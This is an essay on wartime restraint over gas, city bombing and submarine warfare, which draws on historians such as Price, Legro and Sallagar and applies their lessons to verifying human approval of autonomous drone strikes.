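On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship, the *John Harvey*, that was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies wanted the bombs nearby in case Germany used gas first. The mustard mixed with oil in the harbour, where sailors were trying to swim to safety. More than 600 servicemen and sailors needed treatment for mustard exposure. More than 80 of them died, and so did an unknown number of townspeople.

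Hardly anyone in Bari knew about the cargo, and an American medical officer had to work out the cause from the burns and a piece of bomb casing. The Allies could easily have blamed the German bombers, and under strict tit-for-tat that mistake could have started a gas war. However, they had time to investigate and could recover the evidence from the harbour floor.

#### Churchill's minute of July 1944

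Germany began hitting London with V-1 flying bombs in June 1944, and British intelligence expected a much heavier rocket to follow. It estimated that the rocket's warhead weighed three to seven tons, but the actual weight was one ton. On 6 July Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He would use it only if Britain's survival depended on it or if it would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the last war, and he reckoned that Britain could drop 20 tons for every ton Germany dropped.

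At a meeting on 18 July he instead suggested threatening to use gas if Germany launched the rockets. R. V. Jones, a scientific intelligence officer who was there, recalled that some of those present spoke firmly against the idea and nobody spoke for it (Jones and Lewis, 1987, *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*).

The staff replied at the end of the month that the Allied air forces could attack 20 German cities with phosgene or 60 with mustard, but that this would probably not decide the war. They expected Germany to retaliate against London at once, and perhaps against Allied prisoners. In France, gas might help the troops break through, but it might also slow their advance and turn the population against them. General Ismay, who passed on the advice, thought the German government could hold down its frightened population under gas attack, whereas the British public would not suffer in silence.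 Churchill gave way with bad grace, writing that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

### Four explanations

Historians and political scientists have offered four explanations for this restraint: fear of retaliation, the low military value of gas, armed forces that were unprepared for it or disliked it, and a taboo against using it. The July 1944 exchange gives some support to each, so it cannot settle the matter alone.

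Churchill told the chiefs of staff that Germany had never been more tempted to use gas than on the beaches of Normandy, and that only the prospect of retaliation had stopped it. Lewis (2013), a British member of parliament who had studied wartime planning, agrees in *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to The Times, and holds that the Protocol had virtually no effect. Both sides also openly threatened to retaliate. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and in April 1943 he offered Stalin a repeat of the warning after hearing a rumour from Spain (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). German leaders also feared Allied nerve agents, which did not exist. Germany had developed its own, and its experts suspected that the Allies had them too, but Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about them.

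Gas also had drawbacks as a weapon. It depended on the weather, it contaminated ground that the attacker wanted to cross, and by 1939 both soldiers and civilians had masks. The British naval staff saw no requirement for it between ships at sea, according to the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare. Preparations for Retaliatory Measures* (1941). Admiral King, who led the US Navy, thought high explosive more effective pound for pound. But the limited usefulness of gas in general does not explain why it was withheld when it would have been most useful. After the war an American army expert estimated that German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months, a delay Germany had strong reason to want.

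Edward Spiers, a historian of chemical weapons, considers lack of preparedness a main reason gas was not used in the Second World War. This explanation fits Britain in 1940 and 1941 but not in 1944, and Schmidt doubts that unpreparedness would have stopped the Allies if the military situation had required gas. It also leaves open why armies with twenty years' warning had not prepared. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro would look for the answer in what their officers thought was a proper way to fight. American officers disagreed with one another about gas. The head of the Chemical Warfare Service pleaded to use it after the bloody landing at Tarawa in November 1943, but the Army's planners refused because Germany might retaliate with gas against the coming invasion of France.

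#### Price's taboo

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asked why using gas required special justification. City bombing also invited retaliation and was of doubtful military value, yet governments did it routinely. Price traced the difference to a long history of setting gas apart from other weapons, beginning with the Hague declaration, which condemned it before any army had it. On this view, the norm affected how officers calculated the risks and benefits of using gas. Because they saw it as a separate and shameful category, they prepared for it half-heartedly and assumed that its use would open a new stage of the war.

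Franklin Roosevelt is the best example of a leader whose opposition to gas helped restrain its use. In June 1943 he publicly promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas first, and his known opposition kept some planners from seriously considering first use. About three quarters of Americans also opposed it at the time. Lewis is right that the British staff argued on military grounds, but officers who knew that Churchill called moral considerations absurd had good reason to leave them out of their answer. Churchill himself thought that parsons had helped to defeat him on the issue.

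The timing weakens the argument that a taboo kept governments from using gas in the Second World War. Governments had already condemned gas in 1899, yet soldiers were still gassed at Ypres. NDU Press (2020) notes that during the First World War many people expected gas to become a permanent part of warfare, and in 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers judged it no more cruel than several other weapons when used against soldiers. If a taboo did restrain governments in 1940, most of its strength must have come from the experience of 1915 to 1918 and the campaigns that followed.

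### When the victim could not reply

Italy dropped mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, reportedly on civilians and hospital patients too. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, but it did not stop Italy. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with.

Japan had signed the Protocol without ratifying it. It began making gas in secret in 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. Its orders on gas varied with the opponent. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post that excerpts a history of the period, reports that the emperor approved gas for the army in southern China in July 1940. A year later, when the army moved into the south of French Indochina, its chief of staff forbade gas. According to the excerpt, Japan was presumably worried about Western powers that could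 retaliate in kind. The excerpt cites no document for this motive, but the same army under the same government had changed its policy within a year, so a change in moral outlook is an unlikely cause.

| Case | Could the victim reply in kind? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Britain, 1915 | Only after five to ten months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
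| Japan against China, from 1937 | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany against Britain and the United States, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, mid-1945 | Hardly | No |

The pattern strongly favours fear of retaliation as the explanation, though less decisively than it seems. An army without gas usually also lacks masks, so gas works better against it. Italy and Japan may therefore have used gas because it was effective, not only because it was safe. Price's account also fits these cases. He argues that governments understood the ban as a rule among "civilised" nations and felt freer to ignore it against people they placed outside that group. But a taboo that protects only countries with chemical industries is very hard to tell apart from deterrence.

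Fear of retaliation explains American restraint in 1945 least well. Germany surrendered in May, and Japan had produced only 7,500 tons of gas and had lost control of the air. General Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas against Japanese troops in caves and bunkers, and General MacArthur saw no reason to rule out any kind of gas. Public support for using it rose to nearly 40 percent in polls. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected that Roosevelt had ruled it out, and American Heritage found no sign that Marshall ever took the plan to President Truman.

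This is probably the best evidence that moral and political commitments had some effect of their own, but it covers only three months. The invasion of Japan was not due until November, and army planners still expected some Japanese retaliation against civilians in China. If the war had continued, Truman might well have agreed to use gas.

The cases suggest that fear of retaliation did most to keep the major powers from using gas against each other, and that the taboo mattered mainly where that fear was weak. The difference from 1915 was how quickly an enemy could retaliate. In 1944 Germany could expect retaliation within days instead of months, so a first user would have had little time to benefit. Autonomous drones could resemble gas in 1944 more than gas in 1915 if both armies already have the hardware and need only change the software. A rival could then match a violation quickly if it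 noticed, but noticing would be harder than it was with chlorine, which soldiers recognized at once, because a rival could not immediately tell that no officer was overseeing a drone.

### Why the limit was "no gas"

Fear explains why both sides wanted a limit, but they also had to settle on the same one without negotiating. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, examined this problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Armies could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have made more military sense than a complete ban. But each would have raised questions about how much gas could be used, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who could not talk would have answered them differently. "No gas" needed no explanation, and each side could guess that the other would think of it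 too.

Several wartime proposals set the kind of partial limit that Schelling had in mind. Dill wanted to use gas only on invasion beaches. Marshall wanted to use it only on isolated pockets of troops, and not necessarily the most powerful kind. An enemy would have seen that the other side had started using gas, but could not have known where it meant to stop. The Hague declaration had also been a partial limit, and it lasted less than nine months of war.

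Even the rule against gas was unclear in some cases. The Allies used white phosphorus to make smoke and start fires. Shortly before the Normandy landings, British military chiefs worried that it might count as a chemical weapon if aimed at soldiers, and that Germany might respond with gas. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, refused to give up white phosphorus, and Germany did not respond. Apparently a limit can survive some ambiguity if neither side is looking for a reason to abandon it.

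Schelling's argument is better at explaining where a limit will settle than whether anyone will respect it. Italy understood the limit "no gas" and used gas anyway. It is hard to find an equally simple limit for human oversight. "No weapon that attacks people without a person's approval" comes close, but it leaves open what counts as approval, and armies already use machines that fire at missiles on their own.

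### From Iraq to Ukraine

Later cases mostly repeat the pattern of Ethiopia and China. Iraq used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iran in the war of 1980 to 1988, although both had joined the Geneva Protocol. Iran had no chemical arsenal when the attacks began. It had some capacity by the end of the war, but investigators never established that it had used chemical weapons. Other governments did little to punish Iraq, which also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killing thousands of its own citizens. In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe consequences. This suggests that fear of a response other than gas can also deter its use.

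In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the stocks it declared, but it continued to use gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several later attacks, including one with chlorine at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 in response to gas attacks. Outsiders can thus punish gas attacks when the victim cannot, but in Syria they did so too rarely to stop them.

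In Ukraine the limit on gas warfare is weakening over tear gas, where it was always least clear. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so soldiers can easily obtain a gas they are not allowed to use in combat. In February and June 2025 the OPCW reported that samples from near the front contained CS, a common tear gas, but its experts had no mandate to identify who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russia's use of chemical agents had become widespread and included chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine.

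Tear gas rarely kills in the open, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into the path of shells and drones. A Ukrainian commander could respond with the same grenades almost at once, while France needed months to respond in 1915. But Ukraine depends on Western governments, so it has a strong reason not to retaliate with gas, much as it has reason not to retaliate against prisoners.

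## How limits on bombing cities broke down in 1940

Britain and Germany began the Second World War with promises not to use gas or bomb civilians. The promise about gas held until Germany surrendered, but the one about bombing lasted about eight months between the two countries. By September 1940, German bombers were attacking London every night. Morrow, in his chapters for IILJ, judged that limits on attacking civilians had generally failed in the twentieth century, so this failure was not unusual. But historians can date each step of it and know a good deal about what each government believed at the time.

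### The promises of September 1939

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked every government that might join the war to declare that it would not bomb civilian populations or "unfortified cities". The telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, went to London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw. Roosevelt made each promise conditional on every opponent observing the same rules.

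Hitler agreed at once. According to Hansard's *War and civilians german declarations*, he replied that the principle matched his own view and he had ordered his air force to attack only military objectives, provided that enemy air forces did the same. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the reply covered Poland or only Britain. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw nothing in the text that limited it to Britain, but said he knew no more about its meaning than anyone else who read it.

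Britain and France declared in a note of 3 September that they would spare civilians, and the State Department (1939) acknowledged the note two days later. Their orders were stricter than Hitler's. The British Government told its commanders to attack only naval, army and air force establishments, and as far as possible only those where no civilian would die.

The governments had endorsed the same principle but accepted different limits. British orders ruled out attacking a tank factory in a town, Hitler's wording allowed it, and under Roosevelt's wording it depended on whether the town counted as fortified. If a bomber hit the factory and the houses around it, the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had broken a promise.

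At first, neither side gave up much by holding back from bombing cities. In *The Road to Total War* (1969), RAND analyst Frederick Sallagar found that the British feared a "knockout blow" from the air, although Germany could not deliver one until it had captured bases closer to Britain. Hitler hoped that Britain would make peace, and saw terror bombing as a way to finish off an enemy he had already beaten.

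### Warsaw

A minister told the British parliament that German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September (Hansard, 1943). The minister dated Hitler's reply to Roosevelt to 3 September, but the reply mentions a speech Hitler gave "to-day", and he gave that speech on the 1st. Hitler therefore made his promise on the day his air force began attacking the Polish capital. He could still have claimed that his pilots were aiming at military objectives.

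In mid-September 1939 Germany openly loosened the limit. The American embassy in Berlin forwarded the announcement, which is quoted in full in *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*. It accused the Polish authorities of calling on civilians to fight inside their cities, including Warsaw, and said German forces would now use every means they had to break resistance in such places. Germany argued that the limit did not cover Warsaw, without claiming that the limit had ended. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) called the announcement Germany's real answer to Roosevelt. On 25 September German bombers set much of Warsaw on fire, and the city surrendered within days.

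Britain and France did not bomb German cities in response. They had a legal reason to hold back, since a Polish army was defending Warsaw, and they also believed they were weaker in the air. The bombing of Warsaw showed them that Hitler would bomb a city when it suited him, but not that he meant to bomb theirs. Roosevelt still treated the German promise as in force. In a 1940 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Germany (Kirk)*, Hull passed on Roosevelt's appeal to spare Brussels. The appeal cited the German order of the previous September.

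### Five days in May

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked France, Belgium and the Netherlands. That afternoon a few German bombers got lost on their way to a French airfield and bombed the German town of Freiburg, killing 57 people. German propaganda blamed the Allies and threatened fivefold retaliation for any further raid on a German town. German officers soon learned that their own planes had dropped the bombs. The Allies knew they had not bombed Freiburg, so they could easily take the accusation as a pretext for imminent German attacks. Germany carried out no such reprisal that month.

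British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, on the night of 11 May. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Jeffrey Legro thinks this raid may also have been unintended. He mentions speculation that the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command acted without the Cabinet's approval, but finds the evidence inconclusive. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost his head in the battle or that the air force had acted alone, and saw no need to retaliate.

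On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed between 800 and 900 people. Dutch troops held part of the city, and the German army wanted to force a quick surrender. Surrender talks had already begun, but a signal calling off the attack reached only some of the bombers. The Germans regarded this as an attack on a defended city, but early reports put the dead at 30,000 and the British saw it as a massacre of civilians.

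The next day the British Cabinet allowed Bomber Command to attack the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and about 100 bombers set out that night. British air planners had prepared an offensive against the Ruhr before the war, and the German army had just broken through the French front, so the decision may not have been simple retaliation. Sallagar attributes it to both the crisis in France and how the British interpreted the bombing of Rotterdam. Richard Overy's later history, *The Bombing War* (2013), puts much more weight on the crisis. Overy's explanation seems better, because the bombing of Warsaw had not led the Cabinet to attack German industry when the French front was quiet. Rotterdam probably made an existing plan easier to approve.

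According to Sallagar, the Cabinet replaced "purely military objectives" with targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments. British leaders apparently thought they could stop there. But their bombers flew at night to avoid German fighters, and a British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. People in a bombed German suburb could not tell whether the crews had missed a refinery or meant to hit their homes. Bomber Command gradually began attacking towns that it believed contained military objectives. The Cabinet's decision in 1942 to make the morale of German civilians the main target largely approved what crews were already doing.

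### London and Berlin

Germany still did not bomb London deliberately that summer, because Hitler had reserved that decision for himself. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed an aircraft factory and oil refineries about 20 miles east of the city and bombed London instead. Legro says they did little damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious and sent the crews to the infantry.

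Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin for the next night, and Legro says some 100 bombers took part. Churchill had some reason to suspect an accident, since a government that had decided to attack its enemy's capital was unlikely to start with only twelve aircraft. The claim that he knew of Hitler's ban from intercepted messages rests on one uncorroborated interview. But German bombs had killed more than 60 people at Croydon, on London's southern edge, nine days before, so the British might reasonably have thought that the Germans were moving their attacks toward the center of the city.

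In July, Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin and given 1 September as a planning date. Legro takes the date as a hint that Churchill meant to bomb Berlin whatever Germany did. But Churchill had asked for the ability to respond to an attack on London, and a careful government would also set a date for having that ability ready. The raid was probably a real reprisal, and Churchill was probably glad of the opportunity.

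British bombers returned to Berlin several times in the following days. On 4 September Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities, and on 7 September the Blitz began when about 350 bombers attacked the London docks and the crowded streets around them, killing more than 400 people. Hitler presented the attack as retaliation, but Sallagar regards the Berlin raids as an excuse. Hitler had threatened to invade Britain but could not do so safely while the British navy and air force controlled the Channel. Destroying London offered a way out of this embarrassing delay and might even make Britain surrender. Overy also treats the attack as part of Germany's invasion plans, since German commanders believed they had nearly destroyed Britain's fighter force. The Berlin raids may have brought the Blitz forward by some days or weeks, but Germany would probably have attacked London anyway.

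Even then, Germany formally kept part of the limit. On 14 September, Hitler refused his air staff's request to bomb residential districts simply to cause panic, and kept such attacks as a last threat. This would have made little difference to Londoners who lived beside the docks, because bombs aimed at the docks also hit homes.

### A broken bargain or incompatible doctrines

George Quester, an American political scientist, thought that people remembered the war as more total than it was. His *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (1963) emphasized how long both sides limited their bombing. He interpreted this restraint as a tacit bargain between the two governments, which broke down through ambiguity and accident. Nobody had settled which targets were military, and crews could not reliably hit them anyway. Each side saw the other's mistakes as violations, much as a single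 error sets off repeated retaliation between two tit-for-tat players.

This fits the events of late August well, but those of May less well, because in May the Cabinet chose to attack the Ruhr and the possible accident at Mönchengladbach led to no German response. In a later book, which Legro discusses, Quester gave accident a smaller role and suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases and towards London. Legro found little direct evidence for this, and cited Sallagar's point that the fighter force was in much better shape on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

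Legro argued that military culture, an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight, explains why some accidents led to escalation and others did not. If a forbidden method fits those beliefs, officers prepare to use it, treat the enemy's accidents as deliberate and press for a response. If it does not, they play accidents down and look for innocent explanations.

The Royal Air Force had taught since the First World War that bombing an enemy's homeland was the best way to win. Hugh Trenchard, who led it for most of the 1920s, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. The German air force mainly prepared to support the army. Legro therefore expected Britain to respond to an accidental raid and Germany to ignore one. Churchill's change of view supports Legro's argument. On 7 May 1940, he opposed unrestricted bombing because Britain was weaker in the air.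 Two months later, after hearing the air force's advice as prime minister, he saw no way to win without a devastating bomber offensive. But France had fallen in the meantime and Britain had few other ways to hurt Germany, which could also explain the change.

Legro expected both sides to refrain from using gas because neither army liked it. In September 1939, Polish mustard gas killed several German soldiers at a bridge near Jasło. The German command assumed that Polish leaders had not ordered its use, and the army's chief of staff stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. But officers who only feared a gas war would have done the same. Legro's best reply is that British chiefs, who at first ignored Japanese gas attacks in China because India was exposed to retaliation, still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was safe. But they still had reason to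 worry about German gas.

Legro compared his theory with three others on seven cases. The table counts how often each one's prediction matched what happened.

| Theory | When it predicts escalation | Correct, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | When fighting is complex, intense and confusing | 2 |
| Security dilemma | When striking first brings an advantage | 2 |
| Standard organisation theory | When armed forces have trained to use a weapon | 3 |
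| Military culture | When a weapon fits their beliefs about how to fight | 7 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Legro knew the outcomes when he decided what each theory predicted, and he left one case unscored for friction and the security dilemma. In that case, the British submarine *Triton* sank another British submarine by mistake in September 1939. The sinking broke no limit on warfare, but Legro counted it as a success for his theory because British crews had trained to attack warships. He also wrote that friction made escalation equally likely in all the submarine cases, but he scored friction as predicting no escalation in two of them.

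A more general criticism is that military culture may itself reflect a country's interests. Desch concluded in *Culture Clash*, a review of cultural theories in security studies, that these theories may usefully supplement realism, which explains what states do by their power and interests. A realist would say that Britain built bombers because it was an island without a large army, and that Germany supported its army from the air because it expected to fight on land. Legro answers that similar interests did not always produce similar doctrines. Britain expected for years to fight Japan, an island empire that depended on shipping, but the Royal Navy never seriously planned to use cheap submarines against Japanese trade.

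### Submarines and the cost of keeping a rule

Under a 1930 treaty, which the major powers reaffirmed in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first seeing to the safety of the people on board. Submarines had hardly any room for extra people. They also had to surface to stop and search a ship, which exposed them to aircraft, warships and any guns the merchant ship carried.

To illustrate the added risk with invented numbers, suppose a submarine has a 2 percent chance of being lost in each attack if it stays underwater and an 8 percent chance if it surfaces first. After ten attacks, about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰) of the submarines that stayed underwater would survive, compared with about 43 percent (0.92¹⁰) of those that obeyed the rule and surfaced.

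In 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rule that they surface and stop merchant ships before attacking, because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and to keep the United States out. On 3 September, the day Britain declared war, the submarine *U-30* sank the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Its captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser. Legro finds this hard to believe, because the evening was clear and the submarine was close. He blames the German submarine service, which had trained its crews to attack merchant shipping and not to miss an opportunity. In December the British submarine *Salmon* surfaced to stop the German liner *Bremen*, as the rule required, and lost it when a German aircraft appeared. The contrast is suggestive, but Legro is comparing only two captains, and *U-30* was one of 18 German submarines at sea around Britain when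 the war began.

Britain believed the *Athenia* attack was deliberate and took measures to protect its shipping, some of which broke the spirit of the rule. German submariners cited these measures when they asked to be allowed to attack without warning. By October Germany had largely dropped the rule against British shipping, and Britain dropped it against German shipping the following spring. Each side was partly responding to the other, but the German submarine service had wanted the change from the start. In September 1939 a German naval staff officer proposed letting captains sink darkened ships if they logged that they had mistaken them for warships. German officers later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but one biographer of Karl Dönitz, the submarine commander, thinks it was official policy.

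The United States abandoned the rule even faster. On 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American officers had discussed such a policy earlier that year. The order was not a response to Japanese attacks on merchant ships, and Japan could do little to retaliate in kind because its submarines mostly hunted warships. The United States therefore loosened its limits independently, even though an enemy attack came just before.

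The American order is also a problem for Legro's theory. He says the US Navy, like the British, had neglected the submarine between the wars, so its culture should have favoured restraint. The military disadvantage of following the rule and the value of Japan's shipping as a target explain the decision better. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the law on submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the United States had fought in the same way.

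### Which rules about oversight are most exposed

A promise to use "appropriate" human judgment would be as open to dispute as the promise to attack only military objectives. Germany cheated on that promise in 1940, but even if neither side had cheated, Britain and Germany could have disagreed over what counted as a military objective.

The risk that a false alarm ends restraint depends both on how often accidents happen and on how the other side interprets them. Suppose that in any month there is a chance *a* of an accident that looks like a violation, and a chance *m* that the other side treats it as deliberate and drops the rule for good. The chance that restraint lasts *n* months is then

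(1 − *am*)ⁿ.

If *a* is 20 percent and *m* is 10 percent, restraint has a 62 percent chance of lasting two years. If *m* is 80 percent, the chance is under 2 percent, and halving the number of accidents raises it only to about 14 percent. Better software would therefore do less to preserve restraint than a rival's willingness to believe that a malfunction was accidental. Legro's work suggests that an army whose plans depend on autonomous drones will be the least willing to believe this.

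Governments could set up a channel between rival armies in advance for explaining accidents that might look like attacks. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander immediately told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him, though it helped that neither army wanted to use gas.

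A message would not have saved the submarine rule, because crews had to risk their lives each time they followed it. A rule requiring a person to approve every drone attack would be similarly hard to keep under heavy jamming, but much easier to keep for planned air strikes. Covering both with one rule would risk losing human approval in both, as armies learned to make exceptions at the front and then applied them elsewhere.

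## Whether rivals can tell that a human made the decision

An army can respond to a violation only if it learns of one. The victims of gas and bombing knew at once what had happened. When a drone destroys a truck, the survivors know that a drone did it, but they don't know whether an officer looked at the truck before the strike.

The same drone can operate with or without human approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that a force might convert some remotely controlled weapons into autonomous ones by "throwing a (software) switch". They thought it virtually impossible to verify that software has no such option, and expected armed forces to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. Even a successful inspection would prove little, because the army could load different software soon afterwards, as Altmann (2024) pointed out in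 *Verification Is Possible*. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see guns and bomb bays. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

A careless approval is even harder to detect, because the drone receives the same signal whether the officer pressed the button after two seconds or studied the image for thirty.

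### Permission and attention

For a rival, finding out whether an army permits its drones to attack without approval is very different from finding out how carefully its officers review attacks before approving them.

Permission to let weapons attack without a human decision comes from the top, as permission to use gas did, so there will be orders and purchases that spies or captured soldiers can report. Gubrud and Altmann also expected that a force would need to test the weapons extensively in autonomous mode and could hardly conceal those tests. That seems less true now, because an army can get much of the same experience from last-mile guidance, which it doesn't need to hide.

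Human oversight depends on thousands of officers paying attention to the software's output. Like decent treatment of prisoners, that attention can lapse without an order, for example after the software has been right 200 times in a row. A rival's spies would then find no document recording the change, and even a government that sincerely wants its officers to check the output may not know that they have stopped.

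Who can switch off the approval requirement affects how a rival should interpret a strange attack. If only a ministry can do it, one unapproved attack is probably a fault, and a hundred in a week are probably policy. If any crew can do it from a menu, one reckless brigade may be responsible for all hundred. The rival then has to tell a soldier's crime from his army's policy, a problem Morrow described in the treatment of prisoners. So an army that wants its rival to forgive accidents has a reason to lock the setting and tell the rival who can unlock it.

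*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reported a similar worry from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, who said that governments using military AI must both interpret other states' intentions and track how complex systems behave. After a malfunction, a rival has to do both with the same few facts.

### How much a rival has to notice

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the detection formula requires a rival to have about an 11 percent chance of noticing a violation each month. This threshold is low, but the formula assumes that the rival never accuses an honest army.

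Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army makes 1,000 drone attacks a month. When officers approve all of them, an average of two a month still look autonomous to the enemy, perhaps because a link failed or an officer approved an attack unusually quickly. If the army drops its approval rule, the average rises to five. The calculation assumes that attacks that look autonomous occur independently. The enemy must choose how many such attacks in a month it will treat as proof that the army has dropped the rule.

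| Number treated as proof | Chance of catching a violator, per month | Chance of accusing an honest army, per month | Chance an honest army goes 20 months without accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 56% | 5.3% | 34% |
| 7 or more | 24% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 9 or more | 7% | 0.02% | Over 99% |

An enemy that waits for seven limits the harm from false alarms and still detects violations soon enough to deter them. False alarms make the agreement less valuable, which raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence, but at this cut-off it rises only from 11 to 12 percent. If the enemy waited for nine, a violator would expect to get away with it for too long.

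If the army keeps its rule but its officers stop looking properly, the average number of suspicious attacks might rise only from 2 to 2.2 a month. A rival that waits for seven in a month before treating them as proof would detect the lapse less than 1 percent of the time. A rival that treats four as proof would detect it 18 percent of the time, but would also wrongly condemn an honest army 14 percent of the time. No cut-off deters the lapse, even if the army gains much less from it (a T of 3.5 instead of 5). Deterrence depends on how differently honest and dishonest armies behave, and the difference is probably small when the only lapse is in attention.

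### Records that an army cannot rewrite

Since nobody can check the software in advance, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the responsible operator and commander. Both might carry physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
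2. A sealed device computes a hash of this record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.
3. The device stores the hash with the time of the order and sends both to a similar device on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes regularly, while the army keeps the recordings.
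5. Later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of particular attacks, chosen at random or because someone has complained, and check them against the codes.

Gubrud and Altmann called the recording devices "glass boxes" because everyone would know how they worked. An army could not forge a record of approval after a scandal, or delete the part showing that an officer failed to look.

The records would be good evidence that someone at a registered station had given an order. They would be weaker evidence of who gave it, which Gubrud and Altmann admitted is difficult to prove, and weaker still of what that person was thinking. Inspectors who saw an officer approve 60 targets in five minutes could reasonably conclude that the officer had not examined them. But an officer who looked at the screen for thirty seconds before approving a target may not have examined it either.

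The delay is a more serious problem. Altmann suggested that armies hand over recordings once the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, perhaps after months but probably not much more than a year. In the earlier example of a war with a 10 percent chance of ending each month, a year's delay lowers the discount factor to about 0.28, which is too low to deter a violation even if the check never fails. The codes could arrive sooner, and a missing code would be suspicious, but an enemy would still need to know that an attack had taken place.

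The scheme would probably do more to protect honest armies. If a government was willing to give up secrecy, it could release the recording from a malfunctioning drone within days, and the enemy could check that nobody had edited it. Altmann thought secure records could help in this way even without a treaty, if both sides trusted someone to hold the codes.

Small drones fit the scheme less well than the larger aircraft of 2013. Gubrud and Altmann wanted every remotely operated weapon registered and its device inspected periodically, but armies now use small drones in large numbers, and most would not last until an inspection. For a drone that destroys itself, Altmann proposed sending its data to the control station just before the attack. This requires a working link, which a pilot using last-mile guidance usually has when locking on. Altmann acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically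 studied how armies might cheat. One obvious way would be to leave some drones and control stations off the register.

Inspecting control stations would help, up to a point. Inspectors could confirm that the sealed devices worked, and could count the consoles and crews to see whether the army had enough people to approve the attacks it was making. Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* also proposes routine inspections of the places where forces develop, test and store autonomous weapons, backed by each state's own intelligence. But even a fully staffed station wouldn't prove that every drone waited for an officer's approval before attacking.

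### Clues from the fighting

Altmann mentions two signs of cheating that an enemy could see for itself: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. Fast reactions are a useful sign because an army that hid them, for example by programming its drones to wait half a minute, would lose the speed it had removed its officers to gain. But an army that dropped human approval to get round jamming, or because it was short of officers, could accept the delay and would still appear to have a human approving its decisions.

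An enemy can seldom tell from a drone's performance under jamming whether a human chose its target. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant link, so drones that keep hitting trucks in a heavily jammed valley may have nobody controlling them. But a pilot may have locked on before the drone reached the jammers, or may be steering it through a fibre-optic cable. The evidence for autonomy is strong only if the target appeared after the drone had lost its link and the drone had no cable, and an enemy will seldom be able to establish both. An intact captured drone might contain software for choosing targets, which would show that the army had the ability but not that it had permitted its use.

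### What newer proposals would add

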